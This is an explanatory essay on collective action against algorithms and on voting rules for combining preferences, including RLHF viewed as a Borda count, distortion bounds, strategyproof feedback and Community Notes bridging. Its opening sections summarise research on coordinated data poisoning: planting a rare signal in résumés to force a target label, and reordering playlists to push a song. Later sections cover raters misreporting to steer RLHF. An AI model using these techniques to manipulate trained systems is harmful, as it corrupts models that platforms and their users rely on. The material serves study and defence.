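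Take a platform that learns to sort freelancers by skill from their résumés. The group agrees on a signal, such as an unusual character inserted every few lines, and on a target label, such as "database expert". Each member adds the signal and claims the label. The theory uses these quantities:

- α is the group's share of the training data. If 500 of 100,000 résumés belong to members, α is 0.5%.
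- *S* is success, the probability that a randomly chosen person who adds the signal to their résumé will then get the target label.
- ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the signal.

If the model makes the best possible predictions from its training data, then even in the least favorable case

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

| Résumés that already contain the signal | Group's share | Guaranteed success |
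|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | none |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 91% |

The group only has to outnumber the other people whose résumés contain the signal. If the signal is rare, nearly all of the model's evidence about it comes from members. Hardt and colleagues tested this on tens of thousands of real résumés from a freelance platform, in more than 2,000 training runs of a language model. Groups of less than 1% were often large enough.

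However, the members need to control the label as well as the signal. Freelancers can list their own skills, but loan applicants can't enter in the bank's records that they repaid a loan. The group also changes only the evidence the platform uses. The platform's objective is still to predict skills as accurately as it can.

### Fans, playlists and niche books

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) applied the idea to music in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*. In their simulation, fans of a little-known artist add one of the artist's songs to their playlists. One strategy is to place it right after a rare song. If only five playlists contain the rare song and three belong to fans, the recommender learns that the promoted song follows it 60% of the time. The same three insertions after a hit that appears in 10,000 playlists would have almost no effect.

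The researchers used a model released by a major streaming service. Groups that controlled less than 0.01% of the training data got their song recommended up to 40 times as often, on average, as songs that were about as common in the data. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* examines coordination in which a majority helps a minority whose tastes the recommender has failed to learn. In the paper's model, the recommender compresses a table of ratings into a few main patterns by discarding any pattern whose strength falls below a threshold. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which measures how much of the table it accounts for.

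In a simplified example, suppose 100 people rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while 16 people do the reverse. The two patterns have strengths of 10 and 4. If the recommender drops any pattern weaker than 5, it loses the niche readers' pattern and shows them the popular book. Now suppose 50 people in the majority raise their rating of the niche book to 0.8. The strengths become about 11.0 and 5.1, so the recommender keeps both patterns. The 16 niche readers get the book they want, and everybody else, including the 50 helpers, still gets the popular one.

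The paper proves that, under certain conditions, nobody gets a worse recommendation and some people get a better one. But if the helpers rated the niche book above 1, the recommender would treat them as niche readers. Too many helpers can also spoil the effect. If all 100 rated the book 0.8, the strength of the weaker pattern would fall to about 3.1, because liking the niche book would no longer distinguish the minority.

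A test on data from Goodreads, a site for rating books, supports the general idea. The researchers trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then simulated readers who added interactions with ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the simulated group was 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, and it's hard to imagine so many people taking part.

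The guarantee also leaves out the time people spend on books that don't interest them. The paper shows that real campaigns of this sort, which are meant as protests, can benefit a platform that maximizes engagement, because the helpers interact more. When a protest raises engagement, the platform has little reason to change its objective.

### What holds such groups back

Like other forms of collective action, data strikes are vulnerable to free riding. Suppose a successful strike would be worth $2 a month to each of a million users, and striking costs each of 200,000 participants $5 a month in worse recommendations. A successful strike would produce $2 million in monthly benefits for $1 million in costs. But if one more striker raises the chance of success by only 1 in 100,000, that person's expected benefit from joining is a small fraction of a cent a month, far less than the $5 cost. Self-interested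 users will therefore stay out and hope that others strike.

Some people do act for others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* surveyed 100 users and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. But doing this once is much easier than keeping up a strike. Planting a signal takes fewer people and less sacrifice than a strike, but it also has free riders. Anyone who copies the unusual character without claiming the label raises ξ and weakens the signal.

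Withholding data also gives people only limited protection, because other people's data can reveal the same facts. Kasy's imaginary insurer could turn away people who had never shared anything, and a recommender can estimate a striker's tastes from similar users who stayed. Cooperatives can also cause this problem when members license their genetic data, because they disclose something about their relatives, who had no vote.

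A company that loses data can often make up for it by keeping old records, buying data, paying new users to contribute or generating artificial examples. It can also defend itself against planted signals, for instance by stripping unusual characters from résumés before training. The clipping and noise that protect privacy in federated learning would probably weaken a small group's influence as well, since they limit how far a few participants can move the model. A cooperative could use them to make its own model harder to manipulate, but its members would also find it harder to influence a platform that used them.

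Finally, the methods work for any group, including spammers and political campaigns. If two groups plant the same signal with different labels, the best-predicting model in Hardt and colleagues' theory generally predicts the larger group's label, so a group with 0.3% of the data can completely defeat one with 0.2%. Groups with different signals can both succeed if the model has enough labels for both. Places in recommendations are scarcer, so if the fans of every little-known artist reorder their playlists, they compete for the same places, and the best-organized fans gain at the expense of the others.

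## How can conflicting wishes be combined?

People have to decide together whenever one rule applies to all of them, such as how to allocate donated kidneys or how a chatbot behaves by default. Choices about personal feeds can also affect other people. If millions of viewers set their feeds to show more of the same few topics, creators who cover anything else lose their audience, even though no viewer chose that result. Some posts also harm people who never see them, such as a man whose neighbors read a false rumor about him.

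In all these cases, somebody has to pick an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. The food charity used one to combine the votes of 23 models on each delivery. Different rules can produce different decisions from the same preferences, and under some rules people can benefit from lying about what they prefer.

### Three people and one setting

Suppose three members of a club share a feed and have to decide how much of it should be political. They want 10%, 20% and 60%, so the mean is 30%. If the third member claims to want 100%, the mean rises to 43%, which is closer to the 60% that member really wants. The other two can respond by claiming to want 0%, which brings the mean back down to 33% but means that all three have misreported their wishes.

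The median, or middle report, is 20%. The third member can't raise it by claiming 100%, and could only lower it by claiming less than 20%. Similarly, the first member can't lower it. Nobody gains by lying, so the median is strategyproof, but only if people's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one ideal level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose instead that the third member likes 60% best but prefers almost no politics to a little, because a few political posts only start quarrels. By claiming 0%, they lower the median from 20% to 10%, which they prefer.

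The median also ignores how far the outvoted are from the result, so the third member gets 20% whether they want 21% or 100%. Other strategyproof rules can bring the result closer to what the outvoted want. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates a 1980 theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin about *n* people with single-peaked preferences. It covers strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and never pick a result when another would be better for someone and worse for no one. The only such rules add *n* − 1 fixed votes to the real ones and take the median of them all. With fixed votes at 33% and 67%, the club's five votes are 10, 20, 33, 60 and 67, so the result is 33%. It is still 33% if the third member claims to want 100%.

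*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) shows that evenly spaced fixed votes like these also make the result proportional. If a third of the members want only politics and the rest want none, a third of the feed is political, whereas the plain median would give them no politics at all.

### Three topics in one feed

Medians cause trouble when several settings have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose the members now divide the feed among three topics:

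| | Politics | Sport | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wants | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Ben wants | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Carla wants | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Median | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The medians add up to 140%. Scaling them down gives about 29% politics, 36% sport and 36% music. But if Ana claims to want half politics and half sport, all three medians become 50%, and each topic gets a third of the feed. Her total distance from her ideal mix falls from 71 percentage points to 67, so she again benefits from lying.

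Freeman and colleagues solve this by moving the fixed votes, which all start at zero and rise until the medians add up to 100%. If people judge a mix by its total distance from their ideal, nobody can gain by misreporting. But a designer has to choose between proportional shares and avoiding waste. One of these rules gives each topic a proportional share when each person wants only one topic, but it sometimes produces a mix that could be improved for someone without making it worse for anyone else. The only rule in the family that avoids such waste favors majorities. If 100 people want only politics and 99 want only sport, it gives politics the whole feed.

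*Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) presents strategyproof rules outside this family. But it proves that no such rule can guarantee fairer shares in the worst case than this family does if it treats all people alike, treats all topics alike and responds smoothly to reports.

### Arrow's theorem

Many options don't lie along a scale. Suppose a site needs a default feed and can put the newest posts first (A), the most engaging posts first (B) or friends' posts first (C). A third of its users rank these A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so each option loses to another in a majority vote. Whoever sets the order of voting can then pick the winner. C wins if users vote between A and B first and then between the winner and C, but A wins if they vote between B and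 C first and then between the winner and A.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting methods can't avoid problems of this kind either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), revised in 2025, gives the modern form. If a finite group of people ranks more than two options, no procedure for turning their rankings into a group ranking meets all these conditions:

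- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

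The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options. If preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the median voter's favorite comes first. A designer can also avoid the theorem's result by giving up the last condition, or by collecting grades or measures of how strongly people feel instead of rankings. Arrow left out strength of feeling because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Many sets of rankings produce no cycle, so the theorem doesn't imply that every vote fails.

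### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem about honesty. Suppose a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, accepts every possible ranking, and allows at least three options to win. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, the rule always picks the same person's favorite among the options that can win.

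This result doesn't rule out majority voting between two options, or the median when preferences are single-peaked. Cheating can also be hard, because a voter may need to know how others will vote. Having voters grade the options doesn't avoid the problem, because Gibbard proved a similar result for any procedure that doesn't involve chance, whatever people write on their ballots.

If an organizer draws one ballot at random and follows it, nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. A group that makes up a tenth of the voters then has a 10% chance of getting its way. Few people would make a single important decision this way, but the method suits a system that makes millions of small ones. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a single model can have the same average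 effect on each person as such a lottery. They also show that holding a separate majority vote on each choice the model faces is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by lying. Both results assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome. The separate votes record only which option people prefer, because counting how strongly they prefer it would reward exaggeration.

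### Training on pooled comparisons is already a vote

Chatbot developers combine people's preferences, though rarely by holding votes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers. The developer uses all the comparisons to fit one Bradley–Terry score for each answer, then trains the chatbot to favor high-scoring answers. The usual method treats the raters as one person who is sometimes inconsistent.

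Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to a Borda count, the rule the food charity used. The scores rank answers by their average share of wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model is flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A:

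| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. This dependence on C breaks the last of Arrow's conditions. Developers can therefore change which answer wins, perhaps without noticing, by adding a poor one to the comparisons. Raters can also change the winner. If A's three supporters pretend to like B least, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

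A majority can also outvote people who have much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on pooled comparisons therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose mentioning it makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point and the other 20% better off by 10 points. The average user would gain 1.2 points, but the answer that mentions the grant would lose 80% of its comparisons.

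Borda scores and average benefit agree if disagreement acts like random noise that is the same for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always work out the average benefit from comparisons alone. They suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people disagree. Choosing answers by the low end of their range also helped with safety. On data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, a standard scorer rated the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. One version of the low-end method did so for 13%.

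### Comparisons understate strong preferences

*Distortion* measures how much benefit a training method can lose this way. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines it as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

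The theory assumes that each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and compares answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the values multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people pick the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the higher-valued answer 99% of the time.

Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every alternative at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every alternative at 0.1. Users in the minority almost always pick A, but those in the majority have such a weak preference that they still pick A 38% of the time. A and each alternative therefore win about half their comparisons, even though the average user values A at 0.20 and each alternative at only 0.08.

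More raters wouldn't break the tie. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user compares only one pair and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. If developers let training change the model freely, the distortion of RLHF is above this figure and at most its square, about 6.4. In practice they keep the trained model close to the original. Under that restriction, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and in some cases has no limit at all, depending on which pairs the raters compare. An alternative called Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the restriction. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote.

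These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how much benefit today's chatbots lose. They also depend on adding up different people's utilities, which Arrow rejected.

### Raters who try to steer the result

The theory of distortion assumes that raters answer honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who answer dishonestly to pull the model toward their own wishes. The paper assumes that each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of known features, such as its length and politeness. Under one existing method, a single such rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, for example by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

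However, complete protection against strategic misreporting can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. With ten raters, that limit is 10%.

One compromise is to estimate how much weight each rater gives each feature, take the median weight for each feature, and choose the model that does best under cautious estimates. The most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks as raters supply more comparisons, provided these cover a wide enough range of answers. If the number of raters also grows, the result approaches the best possible. But the method assumes that developers can set each feature independently, and some features are linked. For example, an answer can't be both as short and as thorough as possible.

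Some raters may have no settled preference to report. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from existing training data, the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). The inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so they didn't cancel out. Dropping these raters is a choice about who counts, since the kidney studies suggested that careful people can also change their answers on close calls.

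### What a minority gets

Suppose 90 people want one thing and 10 want another. What the ten get depends heavily on the method:

| Method | What the ten get | What someone has to choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote or pooled comparisons | Usually nothing | The options |
| A model that adapts to groups | Their own version | The groups |
| A chosen jury | Influence in line with their seats | The seats |
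| Proportional shares | 10% of the space | What to divide |
| Bridging | A chance to block what the others want | The divide that matters |

A model that adapts to groups avoids the conflict where people can receive different answers. This is simple if nobody belongs to more than one group, but a young nurse, for example, belongs to two. Twenty overlapping groups can produce about a million combinations, far too many to train a model for each. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that trains one model for all the groups and needs only one comparison per user. The method does about as well for each group as Nash learning can guarantee for the population as a whole.

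The new method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that fared worst, the best single mix of coffees would have been worth 28% more than what Nash learning gave it, but only 8% more than what the new method gave it. Covering small groups takes a lot of data, though, because a developer needs about 100,000 comparisons in all to get 1,000 from a group that makes up 1% of users. The developer must also name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them.

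When one decision must apply to everyone, a developer can still choose whose judgment it follows. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a system to predict how each rater would judge something, such as whether a comment is abusive. A developer assigns jury seats to people with certain characteristics. The system fills each seat with a randomly chosen rater who has those characteristics, predicts the jurors' judgments and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result.

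Suppose an insult targets a small group whose members would rate its harm 9 out of 10, while everyone else would rate it 3. If the group makes up 10% of raters, the average across all raters is 3.6. If the group instead gets six of the twelve seats on each jury, each jury's average is 6. Juries can therefore give the people an insult targets more weight than their share of raters. But the jurors are predictions of how people would rate the insult, so the people never consider the case or hear each other's reasons, and the developer decides who is on the jury.

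One way to combine conflicting wishes is to give each a share in proportion to the number of people who hold it. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, October 2026), a white paper written mostly at Columbia University, suggests feeds in which each opinion is as visible as it is common among users. This would reduce the advantage of a loud minority and make quiet but common views easier to see. But an opinion held by 1% of users would get only one post in a hundred, however much the subject matters to them. Yes-or-no rules also can't be divided this way, except by a lottery in which each side's chance of winning is proportional to its support.

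### Bridging across a divide

Bridging favors items that people approve even though they usually disagree. The largest test is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes to add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the core model predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u\cdot f_n$$

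Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is this rater's generosity. The terms $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is large when the two are on the same side. The last term, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. X shows the note to the public if $i_n$ is at least 0.40. The model learns the viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics.

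Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, μ + $i_u$ = 0.2 for every rater, and each rater's viewpoint is either 0.8 or −0.8. A partisan note with $i_n$ = 0.3 and $f_n$ = 0.6 has a predicted rating of 0.98 from raters at 0.8 and 0.02 from raters at −0.8. A neutral note with $i_n$ = 0.45 and $f_n$ = 0 has a predicted rating of 0.65 from both groups. If 90% of raters are at 0.8, the partisan note has the higher average, 0.88, but X publishes only the neutral one.

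The model is designed to penalize a large $i_n$ five times as heavily as a large $f_n$ when fitting these numbers to the ratings, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. This caution helps prevent poor notes from being published on thin evidence, but it also means a good note needs more support before it is published.

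Outsiders can check whether X follows its published rule, which few large platforms allow. *Request a Note* (2025) ran the open-source code on X's data and reproduced 99.7% of the notes' actual statuses. *Community Notes* (2025) cites early research suggesting that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. It adds that bridging can't correct bias by omission. Readers see no note on a false post if nobody writes one, or if one side rejects every accurate one.

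Bridging protects a minority only if the model represents its side of a divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X's official model places viewpoints on a single dimension. If that dimension runs from left to right, a religious minority that both left and right dislike isn't represented as a separate side, so left and right could approve a note over its objections. Even a minority that is represented gains only the power to block. If a whole feed worked this way, a post about how the majority mistreats a minority could be ranked low because the majority disliked it.

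Accounts could also undermine the rule by imitating the other side's ratings for a while and then approving their own side's notes. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) examines coordinated manipulation and lists some of X's defenses, such as looking for groups of accounts that rate together and holding back provisionally helpful notes until more ratings arrive. Under another rule, described in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), people who rated a note as helpful may get negative feedback if the system later classes it as unhelpful. A rater who likes a note but expects it to fail therefore has a reason to stay silent.

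### A daily vote on the algorithm

Cheng and colleagues also propose ways for groups to set a feed's objective directly. In "communal feed curation", a community designs a feed around its shared values and can publish it, with a mission statement, for others to subscribe to. Anyone who dislikes the feed can leave it, as with Bluesky's custom feeds.

Their "daily algorithm ballot" would reach further. People in a region would use a small prompt in the app to say what they want more or less of that day. The platform would combine the answers and announce a result, such as 30% more local news, 15% more viewpoints from across party lines and 20% fewer viral posts. Everyone's feed would shift in that direction for the next 24 hours, although personal interests and follows would still count.

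The proposal doesn't specify a rule for combining people's wishes, and the result depends heavily on which one the platform picks. If people entered percentages and the platform took the mean, they would exaggerate to pull the mean toward what they want. Taking the median of each setting separately would prevent this only for settings that don't compete for the same space, and more local news leaves less room for something else. The platform would also write the questions, so it could order the votes to get the result it prefers.

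The weakest point of voting is turnout, which Cheng and colleagues expect to be low. They suggest a one-click ballot at the top of the feed, limited to one vote per verified account. If 3% of a million users voted, a majority of just over 15,000 could change the feed for everyone. People who choose to vote probably differ from other users, as people who use feed controls do. A platform could instead ask a random sample of users, as some already do in their surveys.

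The best reason to let my neighbors vote on my feed, rather than leaving me to change it myself, is that a vote can influence what many people see at once, and so what creators and newsrooms find worth producing. A whole city asking for more local news might keep a local reporter employed, which one person can't do. A vote that changes every morning seems poorly suited to this, because no newspaper would hire someone based on it. Nobody has tested the idea yet.

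### Who gets a vote, and on what?

Each of these rules applies to a list of voters that someone has already drawn up. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters represent the population. The daily ballot polls users in one region, and Community Notes accepts contributors who meet activity thresholds. The man whose neighbors read the false rumor may have no vote in any of these systems. Giving a vote to everyone affected would still leave disagreement about who that is. A political feed affects its readers, the candidates, and everybody governed by the winner. Voting on who is affected doesn't settle the question, because someone must first decide who takes part in that vote.

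A second question is whether people with more at stake should have more votes. Suppose that each week, a new dispatch rule would save 1,000 passengers 50 cents each and cost ten drivers $100 each. With equal votes, the rule passes by 1,000 to 10, although it costs the drivers $1,000 to save the passengers $500. If votes were proportional to the money at stake, the drivers would win. But people who report their own stakes have a reason to inflate them. Pay records are harder to fake, though they leave out nonfinancial harms, such as being treated as a suspect. Weighting by stakes also favors people who profit from the present system, such as creators who live off clickbait and would lose a lot if the feed improved.

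Finally, someone has to set limits on what voters can decide. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize average welfare while limiting the harm to any one person or group. Their mathematics works for any limit that a model can meet, so someone must choose the limit on other grounds. One natural limit is to give each person the final say over their own feed, but even this can conflict with what everyone wants.

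Suppose a site can show a gory video to Nora, to Max or to neither. Nora hates gore and would most like nobody to see the video, but she would rather watch it herself than let Max enjoy it. Max would most like Nora to watch it and squirm, would next like to watch it himself, and would least like nobody to see it. If each controls their own feed, Nora refuses the video and Max watches it, though both would have preferred that Nora watch it. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can accept all possible preferences, always respect unanimous wishes, and also guarantee each person control over some personal choices. Most people would probably let Nora refuse. Letting her refuse means deciding, before anyone votes, that wishes about other people's feeds count for less than wishes about one's own.
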